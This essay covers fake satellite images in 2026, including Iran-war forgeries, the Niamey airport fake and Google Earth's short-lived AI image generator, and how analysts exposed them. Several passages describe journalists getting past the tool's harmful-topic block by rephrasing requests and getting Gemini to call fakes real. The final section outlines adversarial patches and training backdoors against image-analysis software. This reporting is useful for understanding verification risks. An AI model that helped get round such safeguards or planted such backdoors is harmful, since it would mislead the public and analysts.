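Glaser hoped such images could improve detection software and help researchers learn how much satellites can reveal. The makers know what each image contains, so they can put four trucks beside a building and test whether a program finds four, with and without cloud. A program that does well on invented plants may still do badly on real ones, so it would then have to be tested on real images. Forgers could also use this method.

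### A second picture of the same place

A second satellite image can quickly expose a fake, as it did in the Niamey case. Militants attacked the main airport in Niger's capital on 29 January 2026, and some news reports carried a satellite picture of an airport with smoke and fires. The satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar, had photographed Niamey airport that day. Stephen Wood of the company's news bureau told SpaceNews in May, for its article *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, that staff had compared features on the ground and found that the picture showed a different airport and that AI had generated the smoke and fires.

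The attack was real, and exposing the fake did not disprove it. Channels TV's *What We Know About Niger Airport Attack* (2026) published a Planet Labs image from the same day, which shows damage to hangar roofs. Outsiders did not have to rely on Vantor's account, because Getty Images' *Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack* (2026) offers one of Vantor's pictures for sale.

Wood argues that companies now collect so many images that fakes are easy to expose. Others in the industry made similar arguments to SpaceNews. Adam Maher of Ursa Space Systems said customers could check a picture against a second source, such as radar or ship-tracking data. Luke Fischer of SkyFi, a marketplace for satellite images, said a buyer could compare a picture's stated satellite and time with the satellite's published orbit, essentially as Langbroek did in 2016. All of them sell satellite images or analysis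 of them, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the Niamey case supports it.

Comparison can also catch changes made by the supplier, which a signature would miss because the supplier's signature on the altered image would still be valid. Strick's *OSINT Field Notes #13* (2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg whose buildings were hidden under copied squares of forest on Yandex Maps but visible on other map services. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) bought an aerial image of Volkel, a Dutch air base, and found that trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area.

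Checking a suspect satellite image against a second one is possible only if somebody releases the second image. After the United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet extended its delay on high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied bases from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies said at first that they were not following government orders. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reported that by 6 April Planet was withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public indefinitely, at the US government's request. In July SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring access.

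The companies had a reason, since fresh pictures of a base might help someone attack it. But a forger would want to show those same bases in ruins. A company could still check its own archive and announce that an image was fake, but the public would have to take its word for it. Spy satellites had required similar trust, and commercial images were supposed to improve on that. anlen and Wojciak make a similar point about the power of firms that can debunk a fake or withhold the means of doing so.

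The Washington Post investigated damage to American bases using images from Iran, and verified them with the help of less sharp images from a European science satellite, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Iran was a party to the war and had reason to exaggerate the damage. Its images became useful because they matched those from a satellite it did not control, though a coarse image can confirm a destroyed building much better than a damaged antenna.

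### A treaty that relies on satellites

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was due to expire in February 2026. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for FAS, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's limits and replace inspectors with satellites. Each side would help the other count its weapons, perhaps by opening missile silo doors as a satellite passed, painting codes on mobile launchers and bombers, or uncovering a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. Morić and Korda point out that the two countries observed an earlier agreement, SALT II, until 1986 without on-site inspections.

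How much authentication an image would need depends on whose satellite took it. A government that photographs a silo with its own satellite can already trace the image from the sensor to the analyst. It would need more authentication to prove a violation to other countries without revealing how good its cameras are. It would then probably use commercial images, as would any country that joined an arms-control agreement without good satellites of its own.

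The time of the picture would matter a great deal, because an open silo door counts as evidence only if the image comes from the agreed satellite pass. Somebody could present a genuine picture from last year as today's, which Crosby and Brenning call a replay attack. Forensic software would not detect this, because the picture is unedited. A signature covering the time and place would expose it, provided the satellite's owner could not sign a false time. The painted codes would also need protection, because changing one character could make the same launcher look like two.

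None of this would stop a country from putting dummy cones on a missile. Morić and Korda accept that satellites could not tell nuclear re-entry vehicles from decoys, and they would treat the count as an upper limit on the number of warheads.

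## Fake satellite images in 2026 and how analysts responded

Soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, people were sharing fake satellite images of the fighting. In July, Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth, whose archive Bellingcat had used to expose the Russian slides. Google withdrew the generator a day later. Hanham does not appear to have commented publicly on either episode. Other open-source analysts did, including Matt Korda, who in 2025 had proposed using satellites to check compliance with a nuclear agreement.

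### Satellite fakes of the Iran war

The Tehran Times, an English-language daily linked to the Iranian state, posted the fake that attracted the most attention. Its two pictures supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that the "before" picture was a real Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, but of an American naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "after" picture was an AI-altered copy. Buildings changed shape between the two, but a row of cars stayed in exactly the same places, even though the pictures were supposedly taken a year apart. The post got more than 950,000 views. Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026) reports that versions of the picture in several languages brought the total into the millions.

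Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Images from Planet Labs and the European company Airbus show damage there, but not the damage shown in the fake. Anyone who heard only that the picture was false might have concluded that the base had not been hit. The fake picture of the airport in Niamey carried the same risk.

Another picture showed oil fields burning in Qatar, although Iranian missiles had targeted gas plants there. The picture still had the visible mark of Google's Gemini in its lower right corner. DW also noted that the fire and smoke did not look as they would from orbit. A detection tool called ImageWhisperer rated the picture 73 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but DW treated that figure with caution because such tools produce false positives.

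A more elaborate fake purportedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. Tal Hagin, who studies information warfare, flagged it. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and the news agency AFP detected SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, in the picture. It had already spread across Instagram, Threads and X. The watermark showed that someone had used a Google model, but not who or why.

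Not all the fakes needed AI. Brady Africk, who analyses satellite images at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that in some cases someone appeared to have pasted signs of damage onto ordinary images by hand. Symeon Papadopoulos, a researcher on media verification in Greece, told DW that hardly anyone would notice a small change to a satellite image, because most people have seen so few. The fakes that fact-checkers exposed were mostly crude. A more careful forger would have moved the cars and cropped out the Gemini mark, so these cases don't show how good the best fakes were.

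They also don't show how many there were. Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reported that the New York Times had identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in two weeks. That total covers all kinds of imagery, including explosions that never happened and protesting soldiers who don't exist, so it isn't a count of satellite fakes.

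Some fakes came from accounts that posed as open-source analysts. One used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, but gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". It posted a black-and-white view of the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar with several plumes of smoke. The storage tanks in the image were real, but the plumes were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume repeatedly. MizarVision had warned in February that every account on X using its name was an impostor.

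SpaceNews reported that MizarVision had posted a colour picture on X of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. Stephen Wood of Vantor recognised it as his company's image, from a satellite that records only in black and white, and said that someone had coloured it with AI. If MizarVision has no account on X, as DW says, an impostor probably posted the picture and misled SpaceNews too. The ship really was burning, but the added colours could mislead an analyst trying to tell scorched metal from rust.

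A company's name printed across an image is therefore poor evidence of the image's source, since anyone can copy the name. A digital signature is harder to copy, but few people scrolling through X would check for one. Hagin pointed out that open-source analysts had become useful in this war because they could get around censorship in countries such as Iran. Impostors were exploiting the reputation this work had earned.

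### An image generator in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth. The button captured the part of the map on the screen, the user typed a change, and Google's image model, Nano Banana 2, redrew the scene. A second button let the user refine the result. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) suggested that teachers could use the tool to rebuild Pompeii and architects could use it to fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops. Zhao's team had to train its own network to invent buildings in Tacoma, but the Google Earth tool took about a minute and was free.

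Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, tried it the same day. He made fake images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza, and the tool refused none of his requests. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports that AFP's journalists made images of a nuclear site in Iran, a bomb crater in Russia and an Islamic State training ground in Syria. In *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, an Axios reporter added missile sites to images of Iran and craters to an image of an American air base. These were tests, but GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, said it had already seen people using the tool to create military positions and relabel buildings as schools.

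Google at first defended the feature by pointing to SynthID and to a block on images about harmful topics. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, got past the block by making its requests slightly vaguer. The National's *Google Earth removes AI feature* (2026) reports that Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, only hours after defending it.

In its withdrawal notice, which The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026) reproduces, Google acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It added that the generated pictures had never appeared on the map other users see. This matters to analysts because the archive they use to check other pictures did not change. A forger could still pass off a screenshot as part of that archive, but anyone could check it by opening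 Google Earth at the same place.

The watermarks worked less well than Google had promised. Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* describes a visible mark and a hidden one, and says that users could not download the pictures directly. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* noted that a screenshot got around the download limit and cropping removed the visible mark. The hidden mark, SynthID, should have survived both, but BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that Google's own checker did not find it in van Ess's fakes. BBC Verify got Gemini to call its fakes real. Hive, a company that sells detection software, rated one of van Ess's fakes only 1 per cent likely to be AI-generated video.

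A few informal tests can't establish how often SynthID fails, and AFP's discovery in March shows that the mark can survive in a picture circulating online. Some tests were also severe. In one that Tech Brew describes, a detector gave a score of 0.8 per cent to a screen recording that van Ess had posted on X, where the footage would have been compressed repeatedly. Still, people usually see a fake after it has been copied more than once, so a safeguard for the public has to work on such copies.

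Even a reliable label might not help much. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, credited Google with building a way to detect its fakes but said it was not a full solution (Hong, 2026, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*). In her research on chatbots, people who saw a warning that the chatbot could make mistakes were still more likely to follow its harmful advice. That research concerns text, and people may respond differently to a label on a picture.

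Google described the withdrawal as a pause while it built stronger guardrails. On 7 August, Hong reported that the company had not immediately answered when asked whether the feature would return.

### Korda's false silo

Korda works on nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. While the tool was available, he used it to add a fake missile silo beside a real one in Russia, then published the picture and challenged readers to identify the real silo, which was on the right. He criticised the tool in the Federation's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026).

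He complained mainly that Google's defence left the checking to the public. Someone who sees a dramatic satellite picture is unlikely to upload it to Gemini before sharing it, and social media companies often reward people for spreading outrageous claims. SynthID is more useful to fact-checkers who already doubt a picture, as AFP did in March, but by the time they check it, many people may have already seen it.

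Korda expects such pictures to cause panic and confusion, shift public opinion quickly and discredit satellite image analysis in general. He does not expect them to start wars by themselves or to influence which targets a military chooses. He imagines a government that has bombed a school. It could publish a fake picture that shows suspicious tunnels under the ruins, or one in which the school is still standing. It could also exploit the liar's dividend by calling the real picture fake. Van Ess made the same point about an official faced with a photograph of an atrocity, who gains from the tool without using it because "he needs everyone to know the tool exists".

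Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, had already dismissed open-source evidence as a whole, without mentioning AI or calling any image fake. GIJN reported that when he was asked about a missile attack during the Iran war, in which President Trump had denied American involvement, he said it was under investigation and added that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". Fakes in circulation make it easier for governments to reject open-source evidence in this way.

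Korda's most original worry is that a government with influence over a mapping company could ask it to use AI to make a new silo look like something ordinary. Governments have long pressed these companies to hide sensitive places, usually by blurring them, but blurring tends to draw attention. In 2018, Korda found more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey on Yandex Maps because the blurs showed him where to look. Open-source analysts might never suspect an AI alteration, although another country's intelligence service would have its own pictures.

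This would get around analysts' best defence, which is to compare two pictures of the same site, because nobody has a reason to check an ordinary-looking field. Regular automated comparison of images from rival companies might catch the change, at some expense. Korda gives no example of a company using AI in this way, and Google's tool did not alter the shared map. Specialists would spot his false silo more easily than the public would, because they keep lists of Russian silos and would ask why a new one had appeared without any construction.

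OSINTtechnical, an X account with nearly two million followers, predicted worse, writing of "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery". This is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured the public's trust before and after that day. A tool that lasted a day is unlikely to have changed the minds of people who never heard of it. Korda's claim that trust will gradually decline as fakes accumulate is more plausible.

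### Nuclear crises, and software that misreads real images

Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, presents three crisis scenarios. They involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Drollette's *Introduction* (2026) to the issue quotes Lin's warning that AI could raise the risk of escalation by "overloading analysts" and "compressing decision timelines".

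Fake images can overload analysts even if they convince none of them. If a forger made one picture a minute and an analyst needed two hours to disprove each, an hour of forgery would take one analyst 120 hours, or three working weeks, to clear. Analysts might be slow to reach a genuine picture of missiles leaving their base if it were mixed in with the fakes.

Lin and Korda can both be right, since Korda was writing about the effect of pictures on their own and Lin about a flood of false material during a confrontation. But in a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project republished in April 2026, Lin also makes the much stronger claim that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence. The Iran war offers little support for that claim. The known satellite fakes fooled people on social media, but there is no public evidence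 that any of them changed a military decision.

Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) covers attacks on the AI programs that analyse satellite images. These attacks can use genuine images. Suppose a program scores how likely an image is to contain a missile launcher. An attacker looks for a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the score as low as possible. The program then misses a launcher that a human would still see.

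Somebody who can't alter the image can try to fool the software that analyzes it from the ground. Several studies that Jingjie He cites test "adversarial patches", patterns designed to make software overlook or misidentify the object carrying them. Others examine backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the software's training so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a particular pattern appears. Signing the image wouldn't stop either attack, because the satellite really did photograph the pattern. A better precaution would be to have a person check a sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

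Jingjie He also cites a 2016 report on new satellites for arms-control verification that Hanham wrote with Lewis, Dill and others. The citation directly links the 2026 debate to Hanham's work, but the report is about what satellites can contribute, and citing it is not a reply to any warning of hers about fakes. Korda does not mention her. Analysts who explicitly dispute her on the subject are hard to find, perhaps because she has published so little about deepfakes.

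### Public confusion and formal findings

All the fakes described here could mislead the public, and an earlier AI image, of an explosion at the Pentagon, briefly unsettled financial markets in 2023. Evidence of the effect of the 2026 satellite fakes is mostly limited to view counts, which include people who didn't believe the images and people who shared them to debunk them.

A formal verification finding is an official conclusion that a state has kept or broken a commitment, reached by a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or by a government that belongs to the treaty. No documented case shows a fake satellite image producing a false finding. The Iran-war fakes mostly showed bomb damage, which was not being monitored under any arms-control agreement, and the people who created the false nuclear sites in Google Earth said they were demonstrations. Russia's MH17 slides came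 closer because they concerned an official investigation, but it was a criminal one and the prosecutors rejected the slides. The "dirty bomb" accusation of 2022 led to international inspections, which found nothing to support it.

Inspectors also get their images differently, because a government or agency can order them directly from the satellite's operator, which supplies a record of the sensor, the time, the place and everyone who has handled the file. Wood told SpaceNews that when this record is intact, nobody outside the company could have touched the image. That would stop an anonymous forger on X, but not a dishonest employee or, as Korda fears, a government that pressures the company.

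The protection is weakest when the usual suppliers stop selling images and investigators have to use pictures from a party to the dispute, as the Washington Post did during the Iran war. An agency looking for something as small as a launcher might have no independent image sharp enough to check those pictures against.

The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because governments keep secret much of the evidence behind their compliance judgements. If a fake had misled a government, the public might not find out for years.
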